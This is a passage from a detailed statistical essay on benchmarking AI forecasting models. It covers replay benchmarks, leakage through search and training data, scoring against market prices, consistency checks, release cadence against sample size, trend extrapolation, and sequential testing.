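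For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded evidence at the time instead of reconstructing it later. In September 2026 they chose 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Every two days they sent queries about each question to four commercial search services and stored the results. After the questions resolve, any model can read the stored results in order and forecast as though it were still September. Nothing in the record can be newer than the search that found it, but the method can't be applied to months before the recording began.

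| Benchmark | Questions | Source of evidence | Detectable gap in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTF-3 | 2,386 (2,015 yes-or-no) | Pages saved before resolution | 0.006 |
| FABench | 287 | Archive and screened live search | 0.017 |
| ForecastGym | 150 (144 scored so far) | Search results recorded at the time | 0.023 |

The last column is calculated from the yes-or-no questions scored so far, assuming that the disagreement is 0.10, the events are near even odds and the questions are independent. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that BTF-2, the previous edition, which has 1,417 questions, detects gaps of 0.004. By the same formula, that implies a disagreement of about 0.05.

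Replay can hold everything but the model constant, which matters because other parts of an agent also affect its score. In ForecastGym, switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between models. On BTF-3, GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 when FutureSearch replaced its own agent software with the model developer's, but the same change made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at matched effort. Scores from replays with different search tools or agent software are therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

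### Leakage through search

Search engines can limit results to pages from before a given date, but this does not reliably keep later information out of a replay. An engine assigns each page one date, and the page can change after that. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Yahoo Finance page of Apple share prices that has an old date but a table running up to the present. Tao and colleagues repeated their queries with date filters after the questions had resolved, and for up to 92% of the questions, the new results all but stated the outcome.

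The order of search results can also leak information, even if no page has changed. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. RetroSearch has this weakness because it uses Google's current ranking. FABench's archive search avoids it by using only documents from before the forecast date to rank pages.

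Chai and colleagues let agents search the live web, but had a language model remove results that postdated the question or gave away the answer. On 61 questions, this filter lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100, but only GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 swapped places in the ranking. A model that searches well may find both leaked answers and legitimate evidence. Because the filter is given the correct answer, it can also remove a legitimate forecast that matches it. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which the filter withheld an award-nomination prediction published two days before the announcement.

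Filters also miss some leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* estimates that about 1.5% of the search results its filters kept still leaked later information. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, found a rate of 1.37% in their own system. The share of questions affected can be much larger, because agents in their system can see up to 20 results per question. If leaks occurred at random at this rate, about 24% of questions with 20 results would have at least one, although many leaks would not reveal the outcome.

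A few leaked outcomes can decide a close comparison. A model can get a Brier score near zero on a question whose outcome has leaked to it, compared with about 0.13 for a typical forecast on BTF-3. If the outcomes of 3% of the questions have leaked to model B and none to model A, B's average score improves by about 0.004, which is the gap that BTF-2 can detect. If the same outcomes have leaked to both models, neither gains an advantage, but fewer questions are left to distinguish them.

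### Leakage through training

Claude Opus 5 leads the other single models on BTF-3, but its training data runs to May 2026 and the questions are set in late April and May. FutureSearch therefore tested the model for leakage in several ways.

| Test | Sign of leakage | Result for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | It can name the winners of events in May 2026 | 0 of 5 correct |
| Timing | Its lead is largest on questions that resolved close to the end of its training data | Its lead was smaller on these questions |
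| Confidence | It gives unusually many near-certain forecasts | Fewer than most other models |
| Research records | Its searches or sources reflect later knowledge | None found in the cases checked |

The recall test is weak on its own. Knowing about 11% of the outcomes would be enough to produce Opus 5's 0.014 lead over Opus 4.8 on the yes-or-no questions, and a model that knew 11% of all events would still recall none of the five tested events about 56% of the time. But the five included the Eurovision Song Contest and the Champions League final, and a model that doesn't know who won those is unlikely to know more obscure outcomes. The timing test is stronger, because the training data could contain outcomes only for questions that resolved before the data ended.

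FutureSearch acknowledges that it cannot rule out an advantage for models with newer training data. Even if such a model knows none of the outcomes, it knows more about recent events and can therefore search more effectively. Among the eight single models on the leaderboard, the rank correlation between the date their training data ends and their accuracy is about 0.86. Newer models are also better in other ways that are hard to separate from recent knowledge, so this correlation doesn't measure how much recent knowledge helps.

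### Newer models leave less of the past to replay

A replay question is valid for a model only if its forecast date comes after the model's training cutoff. Comparing two models requires questions that are valid for both, so the forecast date must come after the later of the two cutoffs. The outcome must also be known by the day of the test. If the later cutoff was g days before the test, an evaluator can therefore use about g − h forecast dates for questions with a horizon of h days.

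| Days since the later cutoff | Dates for 7-day questions | Dates for 30-day questions | Dates for 90-day questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 173 | 150 | 90 |
| 100 | 93 | 70 | 10 |
| 50 | 43 | 20 | none |

According to Paleka and colleagues, the gap between the end of a model's training data and its release has been shrinking. This leaves fewer usable dates when a model is released, and the longest forecasting horizons are lost first. Replay can't test current models on ten-year questions, because their training data covers most of those ten years.

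Stated cutoffs are also unreliable. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its knowledge ran to November, it correctly dated the 15 November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. It could have guessed the date from earlier reports. Paleka and colleagues recommend adding a buffer of a few months or using the model's release date as the limit. The release date is safer, but it leaves no past questions to test a model on the day it comes out. ForecastGym uses the release date, so a model released in December cannot be tested on the September questions.

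Benchmarks must therefore keep adding recent questions. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) planned for this when they introduced the first edition of *Bench to the Future*. Their method requires saving web pages while the questions are still open. FABench can create questions for any past date that its archive covers, and an earlier run for 1 March 2026 produced 532 questions.

Writing questions after the event can make the answers easy to guess, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one dataset generated from news articles. FABench's developers reduce this risk by selecting events from calendars and news published before the forecast date, and by calculating thresholds from earlier figures. They acknowledge that they could see the outcomes when they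 wrote some of the questions in the first release.

### Whether replay rankings match live ones

Wildman and colleagues concluded that replay could produce results comparable to live forecasts, and FutureSearch says that the two methods produce similar rankings. Chai and colleagues compared replay scores with scores from one week of FutureX, a live benchmark, and found a correlation of 0.92 across 11 runs.

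Those 11 runs came from only five methods, four of which used GPT-5.4. Repeated runs of one method share a live score, so they add little evidence about whether replay ranks methods correctly. A correlation of 0.92 across five independent methods would have a 95% interval from about 0.20 to 0.99. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that replay can correctly rank models whose accuracy is similar.

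FutureSearch developed its own agent largely through replay, and the agent also does well on live questions. It came second of 284 bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament and was 19th of 506 entries on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard. Its rank in 11 short MiniBench tournaments varied from first to 17th. This shows that replay can help a company build a good forecaster. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* also publishes the benchmark's scores, but it takes them from FutureSearch, so it is not an independent check.

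An evaluator could check replay more directly by running the same agents live and then replaying the same questions later. Because the outcomes would be the same in both runs, any change in the gap between two agents' scores would come from the replay or from randomness in their answers. Running each agent several times would show how much of the change came from randomness.

### Scoring against a market price

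Scoring open questions at the market price, one of the remedies for early resolution, also lets an evaluator compare models before any question resolves. If a model answers q and the market price m is the true probability, the expected Brier score derived at the start becomes

(q − m)² + m(1 − m).

The second term cancels in a comparison, so the difference between two models' scores depends only on how far each forecast is from the price and is not affected by luck in the outcomes.

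Scoring forecasts against the true probabilities can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. In the earlier example of two models with typical errors of 0.20 and 0.21, a comparison needed about 43,000 resolved questions if the errors were uncorrelated and 4,600 if their correlation was 0.9. With the true probabilities, it would need about 3,300 and 640 questions, and none of them would have to resolve. The remaining noise arises because the difference between the models' scores varies from question to question.

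But a market price can differ from the true probability. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and the market gives it 70%. Model A forecasts 60%, while model B copies the market.

| Model | Expected score against the outcome | Expected score if the price is treated as correct |
|---|---|---|
| A (60%) | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| B (70%) | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Model A is better, but scoring against the market price ranks Model B higher. No forecast can score better than one that equals the price, so a model cannot gain from being more accurate than the market. This method is most misleading for the best models, because they are more likely than weaker models to be right when they disagree with the market.

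ForecastBench has scored open market questions this way since its first version. In Karger and colleagues' results, the top ten language-model entries had all seen the crowd's forecast. Showing it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved the model's score on market questions from 0.133 to 0.107, while its score on dataset questions stayed at 0.138. Some of this improvement was probably real, because the crowd's forecast also helps a model predict outcomes. But on open questions, moving closer to the crowd improved the score whether or not the crowd was right.

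### When a market price preserves the ranking

In 2017 Jens Witkowski and colleagues introduced the term "proxy scoring rule" for a score that uses a substitute, such as a crowd forecast, in place of the outcome. The algebra of the Brier score shows when such a substitute preserves the ranking of two models. Let the price be m = p + c, where p is the true probability and c is the market's error. If A answers q and B answers q′, then

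gap measured against the price = true gap − 2 × average of c(q′ − q).

Both gaps are B's score minus A's. The last term is zero if the market's errors are unrelated to the differences between the two models' forecasts. Scoring against the price then gives the correct gap on average, even if individual prices are wrong. If B's forecasts tend to be higher than A's where the price is too high, and lower where it is too low, B gets an undeserved advantage.

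The ranking can also be correct despite some bias, as long as the last term is smaller than the true gap. For example, suppose prices are typically off by 0.05, the models typically disagree by 0.10, and the correlation between the market's errors and the models' differences is 0.4. The bias is then 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.4, or 0.004. This would not reverse a true gap of 0.02, but it could hide or reverse one of 0.004. Whatever the correlation, the bias here cannot exceed 0.01, so it cannot reverse a true gap larger than that.

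If a model copies the market price, its errors correlate with the market's, which biases the comparison in its favor. If B copies a price that is typically off by 0.05, and A's errors are unrelated to the market's, B gains an unfair advantage of 0.005. An evaluator can reduce this bias by hiding market prices from the models, including prices on the web pages they read. FABench removes pages from known prediction-market sites, and ForecastGym hides search results that show the market price of the question being asked.

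A score against the market price also stays proper only if the forecaster's expected price equals its own probability for the event. This is because the expected value of (q − m)² is lowest when the forecast q equals the expected value of the price m. If a model's probability for an event is 60% but its expected price is 70%, it gets its best expected score by answering 70%. Training a model on such scores would therefore teach it to predict the market.

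Using a later price avoids part of the problem. If a model answers 60% when the price is 70%, and the price falls to 60% over the next month, scoring against the new price credits the model for being right early. The evaluator has to wait for the price to move, but not for the question to resolve. The random part of the paired difference then has a variance of

4 × variance of the later price × (q′ − q)².

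If the later price has a standard deviation of 0.10, its variance is 4% of the variance of the outcome of an event with even odds. Telling a perfect forecaster from one who is always off by ten percentage points would then take about 31 questions instead of 785, provided that the later price is right on average. But related markets often move together, so the effective number of questions could be much smaller than the total.

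### Logical consistency checks

Consistency checks can reveal errors in a model's forecasts without outcomes or market prices. Suppose a model gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning an election and the Republicans a 60% chance too. Someone could sell the model a contract on each party for 60 cents, with each contract paying $1 if that party wins. The seller would receive $1.20 and pay out at most $1, making a profit of at least 20 cents whoever wins. At least one of the forecasts must therefore be wrong.

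Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this idea to measure ten kinds of inconsistency. Their measure is the largest profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker whose prices are the model's forecasts. For an event to which the model gives probability a, and its opposite to which the model gives b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

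The profit is zero when a + b = 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give a profit of 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100%.

The researchers applied the checks to forecasters built on eight language models and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores. One question set came from forecasting platforms and the other from news articles. The table shows correlations between inconsistency and Brier score, so a positive number means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last row uses errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

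| Check | What it requires | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU errors | | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy much better than the exam did on both sets. Taken together, though, the ten checks predicted it only slightly better than the exam, which suggests that much of the relationship arises because more capable models do well on everything. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their selection of forecasters was too limited to guarantee that the pattern would hold for later models.

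A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, even though its forecasts contain no information about the world. It fails the conditional check because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one or two of the checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate. Training a model to pass the checks could therefore make them less useful as a test.

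Consistency checks are most useful for questions with very long horizons. Paleka and colleagues created 3,000 sets of related questions that resolve by the end of 2028, and evaluators can use them now to test whether a model's forecasts are consistent.

### FutureSearch's measure of consistency

According to FutureSearch, the best current agents rarely fail simple logical checks, so the company looks for forecasts that are logically consistent but implausible together. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. The two forecasts break no rule of probability, but they imply an 87.5% chance that Austria is among the targets if Russia does invade such a country.

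The company measures inconsistency as the average number of percentage points by which the reviewing model changes each forecast in the revisions described earlier. The reviewer works in date order and uses only questions the agent could already have seen. Claude Opus 5 needed the least change, at 0.96 points per question, and Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, at 2.04. They were also the most and least accurate of the nine agents, respectively.

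Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Consistency scores differed significantly for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 pairs for Brier scores on the same questions. FutureSearch calls consistency the best signal available today of which agents to trust when forecasts extend too far ahead to test.

The revisions improved all nine agents' Brier scores, four of them significantly, and the agents whose forecasts changed most tended to improve most. This differs from the result for GPT-4o-mini, probably because Paleka and colleagues' adjustment only made a model's own numbers consistent with each other, while FutureSearch's reviewer can also judge which number is wrong.

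This makes the measure harder to interpret, because the number of points moved depends on the reviewer's own judgments as well as the agent's consistency, much as a score against a market price depends on traders' opinions. If the reviewer makes the same errors as one agent, it may leave that agent's forecasts alone and change a better agent's. Repeating the analysis with reviewers from several companies would show how much the ranking depends on the reviewer.

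### What nine agents can show

With only nine agents, a rank correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.97. The true interval is probably wider, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each appear in more than one version. Still, the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The two rankings have the same best agent and the same worst agent, which would happen only once in 72 times if they were unrelated.

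A more plausible explanation for the correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy is that newer and more capable models do better on both. Training cutoff date, which can be known without collecting any forecasts, also predicts accuracy on the BTF-3 leaderboard, with a correlation of 0.86 among eight models. The two correlations come from partly different sets of agents, so they don't show which predictor is better. But because the 0.85 comes from models of different ages, it is weak evidence that consistency can be used to identify the more accurate of two equally recent models.

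The comparison of 26 pairs with 22 does not settle this either, because a significant difference in consistency does not show which agent is more accurate. Average answer length might separate even more pairs, but that would not make it a measure of accuracy. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.85 implies that they order about 30 of the 36 pairs the same way. The pairs they order differently are probably those with similar accuracy, where an evaluator most needs help.

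An agent that does no research and answers every question with the long-run frequency of similar events could make forecasts that fit together well but miss everything specific to the case. This is a more realistic concern than the one FutureSearch raises, that an agent could answer 50% to everything and be perfectly consistent but useless. Such an agent would not be consistent by the standard of FutureSearch's own example, because giving 50% both to an invasion of Austria and to an invasion of any country implies that Austria is certain to be a target if any country is invaded.

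FutureSearch built the benchmark, the agents' research software and the consistency measure. It also sells access to its forecasting system, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The company has said it will publish its analysis code. That would help others check the calculation, but they would also need to test the measure on other agents and questions.

The most useful test would use pairs of agents that are close in accuracy. Before a new set of questions resolves, an evaluator could record which agent in each pair is more consistent, and then check how often that agent is more accurate. For one pair with a true gap of 0.004 and a disagreement of 0.10, confirming which agent is more accurate would take about 4,900 resolved questions near even odds. A test across many pairs could use fewer questions per pair, because it would need to show only that the more consistent agent is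 usually more accurate.

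## Whether the evidence arrives before the next model release

A pessimist could argue that forecast records will never help anyone choose between current models. The argument has four premises:

1. Each model forecasts only slightly better than the one it replaces.
2. Detecting so small a gap takes thousands of resolved questions.
3. Far fewer questions than that resolve before the next release.
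4. Once the next model is out, nobody needs a verdict on the old ones.

The sample-size formula implies that a comparison needs thousands of questions, at least for separately trained models whose forecasts disagree by 0.10 or more. Whether the other premises hold depends on how fast models improve, how often developers release them and what the evaluator wants to know.

### How fast forecasting improves

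In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated how much the best models on ForecastBench improved each year, in difficulty-adjusted Brier score:

| Questions | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| All questions | 0.016 |
| Dataset questions | 0.020 |
| Market questions, price shown | 0.015 |
| Market questions, price not shown | 0.036 |

Models that copy the market price have little room to improve, so the rate of 0.036 better reflects progress in the models' own judgement on market questions.

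A later comparison found almost the same overall rate of improvement. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) gives a score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20, run a year later. At a rate of 0.015 or 0.016 a year, the scores of two models released 50 days apart would differ by about 0.002.

No newer yearly rate appears to be public, but two snapshots of the leaderboard suggest faster progress in 2026. According to Good Judgment, the best AI system in April had a Brier score of about 0.059 on market questions, against 0.039 for the superforecasters. Dominus found that by August a system from Cassi AI was ahead of them by 0.005. The superforecasters' forecasts had not changed, so the best AI score had improved by about 0.025 in four months, five times the improvement expected at a rate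 of 0.015 a year.

Some of that improvement was probably luck, because Cassi's August score was the best of several hundred scores and had a standard error of about 0.009. Cassi's entry also combines several models with search tools, so its progress need not come from better models. An earlier version improved by almost 0.01 when a language model reviewed any forecast that differed greatly from the market price. At 0.016 a year, that equals about seven months of progress.

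In Metaculus's tournaments, the top bots' deficit to the professional forecasters shrank by 18.8 points per question between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The two seasons' intervals imply a standard error of about 4.7 points for this change, so luck is unlikely to explain it (p < 0.0001). Fewer than 200 questions were enough to detect the change, but bot makers also had about nine months to improve their software, so newer models may not account for all of it.

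Neighbouring models' scores are much closer together. In the same spring tournament, Metaculus's own bot built on GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points per question, with a 95% interval from 7.2 to 15.5, and the one built on its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 8.6 (5.1 to 12.1). A bot built on o3, an older OpenAI model, scored 8.5. About 297 questions were too few to tell whether GPT-5.2 was better or worse than either of the other two models. The newer Claude models that Li and colleagues tested were not significantly better than the older ones either.

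Most successive models therefore seem to differ little, as the argument assumes. But progress is uneven, and a yearly average doesn't show the occasional jump that is large enough to detect with a few hundred questions.

### How long a model stays current

Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That is about one every 16 days. The last of them, Neon, scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, one point higher than its predecessor, Carbon.

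The pace of releases differs between product lines. Fortune (2026) counted four models in Google's cheaper Flash line within 106 days, or one about every 35 days, while the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, promised for June, had still not appeared in early September. An evaluator following the flagship line had plenty of time that summer for forecasts to resolve before the next release.

Epoch AI's release dates show a similar mix of long and short gaps in earlier years. The models that set records on its index of general capability between September 2024 and April 2025 came out 96, 104 and 16 days apart.

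Older models can remain relevant after a new release. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that Neon replaced Argon, a Gemini 4 model, in Google's app only weeks after Argon's release. The programmer Simon Willison points out that Google left Argon out of the table of Gemini 4 models in its announcement. A comparison of Argon with another model would have come too late for most users of the app. But the table still listed Carbon and a cheaper model, Hydrogen, so comparing Neon with either of them remained useful.

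Old models also stay in use as components and reference points. Metaculus was still running its o3 bot in April 2026, a year after OpenAI released the model. A developer who wants to know whether a new training method improved forecasting needs the answer even if the models being compared are no longer available.

### Gaps and questions on one calendar

Suppose an evaluator starts asking both models 36 questions a day on the day the newer one comes out, with the earlier mix of 7-day, 30-day and 90-day horizons. The table gives the minimum detectable difference for a disagreement of 0.10 and events near even odds. The last column assumes that related questions reduce the effective number of questions by a factor of 2.8, as in the earlier example with clusters of ten.

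| Days since release | Resolved questions | Detectable gap, independent questions | Detectable gap, related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 756 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| 90 | 1,716 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 120 | 2,796 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

The next table shows how far apart two models should be if progress is steady.

| Days between releases | Expected gap at 0.016 a year | Expected gap at 0.036 a year |
|---|---|---|
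| 50 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 120 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| 365 | 0.016 | 0.036 |

With releases 50 days apart, the expected gap at the lower rate is about a fifth of what the evaluator can detect by the next release. Confirming that gap would take about 16,300 questions and 16 months. For models released 16 days apart, like the Gemini 4 releases, the expected gap is 0.0007, and confirming it would take about 160,000 questions and 12 years.

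A longer release interval helps in two ways, because the models differ more and the evaluator has more time. At 0.016 a year the expected gap and the detectable gap meet when releases are about 121 days apart. This break-even interval is the shortest one at which a comparison of neighbouring models reaches 80% power before the next release:

| Supply of questions | Break-even at 0.016 a year | Break-even at 0.036 a year |
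|---|---|---|
| 36 a day, independent | 121 days | 77 days |
| 36 a day, related | 163 days | 103 days |
| 360 a day, independent | 63 days | 40 days |

Asking ten times as many questions only halves the break-even interval, because models released closer together also differ less. Even 360 independent questions a day would not be enough for the Flash models, let alone the Gemini 4 releases. With 36 a day, a company that released a model every four months would be close to break-even.

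These figures may be optimistic. Li and colleagues' intervals imply that, without search tools, two versions of Claude Sonnet disagreed by at least about 0.13 and two versions of Claude Opus by about 0.16. At those levels, the detectable gap after 50 days rises from 0.010 to between 0.013 and 0.016. Agents that read the same news may disagree less, and two versions that differ only slightly may disagree by much less than 0.10, which would shorten the wait.

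Replay on FutureSearch's 2,015 yes-or-no questions could detect a gap of 0.006 on release day if all the questions were valid for both models. That gap is smaller than 50 days of live questions could detect in this example, but it is still almost three times the expected gap between models released 50 days apart.

### Larger gaps and safe replacements

Many choices are between models more than one release apart. Someone who upgrades once a year compares models with an expected gap of 0.016, and detecting that gap takes about 310 questions and so about 32 days. Models a year apart probably disagree more than consecutive releases do. With a disagreement of 0.15, the comparison takes about 690 questions and 48 days, still well within a year.

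Products on sale at the same time can also differ by more than successive versions do. Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If models improve by 0.016 a year, that is a gap of 0.008, which an evaluator could detect in about 70 days if the disagreement were 0.10.

A sudden loss of accuracy is even easier to detect. If a new version is worse by 0.02, about 200 independent questions are enough to detect the drop with 80% power, and these resolve by day 24. If the questions are related, it takes about 42 days. An evaluator can therefore warn users about a serious decline even though the same record cannot rank two similarly accurate models.

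Sometimes users only need to know that a new model is not much worse. According to Artificial Analysis, Neon cost about 17% less per task than Carbon and took about 40% less time. A company that wants those savings needs to rule out a loss in forecasting quality large enough to outweigh them, but it does not need proof that Neon forecasts better.

Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The evaluator first chooses the largest loss that would be acceptable, then tests whether the true loss is smaller. If the two models are in fact equally good and disagree by 0.10, ruling out a loss of 0.01 in Brier score with 80% power takes about 620 questions, using a one-sided 5% test:

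n = 6.18 × 0.10²/0.01² = 618.

In the example, that many questions resolve by day 45. Ruling out a loss of 0.02 takes about 155 questions and 20 days. The result does not show which model is better, but it may be enough for a buyer who is offered a cheaper model to decide.

### Why a trend can be clear when neighbours are not

A trend uses the differences between all the models, including those released far apart. Epoch AI's index gives an example from general capability, with 90% intervals:

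| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

The interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro overlaps those for o1 and o3, but the intervals for o1 and o3 do not overlap each other. The rise over the whole period is clear, and Epoch AI estimates it at 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

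Suppose developers release eight models 50 days apart, each with a forecast score 0.0022 better than the last. If each model has answered 756 independent questions, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about 0.0036. A test comparing two consecutive models then has only a 9% chance of finding a significant difference. A straight line fitted to all eight scores has a slope about 5.5 standard errors from zero, so a test of the slope is almost certain to detect the trend.

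For K equally spaced models with independent errors of equal size, the ratio of signal to noise is larger for the line than for one neighbouring pair by a factor of

√(K(K² − 1)/6).

The factor is 1 for two models, 3.2 for four and 9.2 for eight. Much of the gain comes from the longer period covered, because the eight releases span almost a year.

Real models improve by a different amount each time. If their true scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.005, the slope in this example is only about 2.5 standard errors from zero. More questions cannot reduce that scatter, so the evaluator has to wait for more models.

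A clear trend is weak evidence about any particular release. If models improve by 0.016 a year, the expected improvement over a month is 0.0013, and a scatter of 0.005 around the trend is several times larger. Under those assumptions, the newer of two models released a month apart would truly be better only about 57% of the time.

### Records and repeated luck

ForecastBench's extrapolations follow only the best models to date. This biases them, because a model can set a record partly through luck and the number of attempts keeps growing. If every entry were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.005, the best of 10 entries would on average appear 0.0077 better than it was, and the best of 100 would appear 0.0125 better. Going from 10 entries to 100 would therefore improve the record by almost 0.005 on average, with no improvement in forecasting.

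One participant quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* made the same objection to comparisons with the human score, arguing that with enough evaluations, some model will eventually pass it by chance. The objection is sound, but this effect cannot explain many entries improving together. Fitting a trend to every model from a few developers, including those that set no records, would avoid most of the bias.

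A trend fitted to only a few points can also have the wrong sign. A line through the bot team's scores in Metaculus's first four seasons, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, falls by 3.5 points a quarter, with a margin of error of 4.3. Extending the line to spring 2026 gives a score of about −30, but the actual score was −1.25.

Metaculus did not draw that conclusion, noting that the bots' true score might have been about −15 in all four seasons. Even so, anyone extrapolating from those seasons would have missed the jump that followed. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.784 for the next change, from −1.25 to −0.26 in summer 2026. This implies that Metaculus can reliably detect only changes of about ten points or more between neighbouring seasons.

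### The moving date of parity

ForecastBench's developers used their trend to estimate when AI systems would match the superforecasters. The estimates moved by six months between October 2025 and March 2026:

| Published | Scale | Expected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Brier score | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | Brier score | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
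| March 2026 | Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

The expected date moved from November to March on the same scale, while the reported gap between the superforecasters and the best AI system stayed at 0.017. Small changes in the data are enough to cause a shift of this size. At a rate of 0.016 a year, an error of 0.005 in the measured gap moves the expected date by almost four months.

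The further move from March to May came only from the change of scale. Because the index uses the square root of the Brier score, a trend that is linear in the Brier score is curved on the index. In the scores reported in January, an improvement from 0.117 to 0.102 in one year adds 2.27 points to the index, and reaching the superforecasters' 0.086 requires another 2.61. At the same yearly pace, the remaining gap would close in 12.8 months on the Brier scale and in 13.8 months on the index.

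Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strong evidence that progress is closer to linear on one scale than on the other. They also warn that the lines are based on a few leading models over about two years, and that the intervals do not allow for progress speeding up or slowing down.

The separate estimates for the two kinds of question are another reason for caution. In January, the developers expected parity in June 2026 on dataset questions and in August on market questions, but in November overall. If one system followed both trends, it would reach overall parity between June and August, because the overall score is the average of the dataset and market scores. The most likely explanation is that different systems led on the two kinds of question, so the three trend lines described different sets of leaders.

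The Forecasting Research Institute then reported likely parity in July 2026, ten months earlier than the date in its latest estimate. July lies inside all four intervals, so the report did not contradict them, but intervals of almost two years or more exclude very little.

The July announcement also used a different criterion for parity. The extrapolations estimated when two lines would cross, while the July tests checked whether the data could rule out equal accuracy. Weaker evidence makes equal accuracy harder to rule out, so it tends to produce earlier findings of parity.

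### Checking the leaderboard every night

ForecastBench updates its leaderboard nightly, which gives readers many chances to see a lead that is due to luck. The usual 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single test on a day chosen in advance. If an evaluator tests two equally good models after each of several equal batches of outcomes, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm grows:

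| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | about 37% |

*Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates how the chance of a false positive grows with repeated testing. The chance approaches 100% with unlimited testing, but it grows more slowly than it would for independent tests because successive tests share most of their data.

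Dominus found 121 versions of the tournament leaderboard published between early March and mid-August 2026. An AI system first appeared above the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June, about two weeks before the institute's announcement. Because the scores are noisy, a lucky fluctuation can put a system ahead before it is actually better, so the first observed crossing tends to come before the true one. The best systems were improving by 0.015 a year on market questions, so a fluctuation of one standard error in the gap (0.012) is equivalent to almost ten months of progress.

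An evaluator can avoid false alarms by choosing one test date in advance and ignoring the leaderboard until then. But if a new model is much worse than its predecessor, users would want to know sooner. Two statistical tools, e-values and confidence sequences, let an evaluator check the results every night and stop at any time.

An e-value can be understood as the winnings from a series of bets. To test whether model B is better than model A, the evaluator starts with $1 and bets on B. After each question resolves, the money is multiplied by

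1 + λ × (A's Brier score − B's Brier score),

where λ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the evaluator chose before the outcome. In the growth example, with A at 70%, B at 90% and λ equal to 1, the money grows by 8% if growth exceeds 0.6% and shrinks by 32% if it does not.

If B is no better than A on any question, the bets do not make money on average. The chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is then at most 5%, however often the evaluator looks, by a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939. So the evaluator can declare B better on the first night the total reaches $20. To allow for either model being better, the evaluator runs a second series of bets on A and raises both targets to $40.

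Henzi and Ziegel (2022) developed tests of this kind for probability forecasts in *Valid Sequential Inference on Probability Forecast Performance*. A positive result from the bets above shows only that B was better on at least some of the questions. Choe and Ramdas, in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, instead estimate the average gap so far, using a confidence sequence that gives a new interval after each outcome. There is a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true average gap at the time. The method allows the gap to change, so it suits models whose knowledge becomes outdated.

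### What continuous checking costs

A test that can be stopped at any time requires stronger evidence. The table compares testing plans at 80% power for a true gap of 0.01 and a disagreement of 0.10. The last two rows use a normal approximation. Choe and Ramdas's intervals do not rely on that approximation and are usually somewhat wider.

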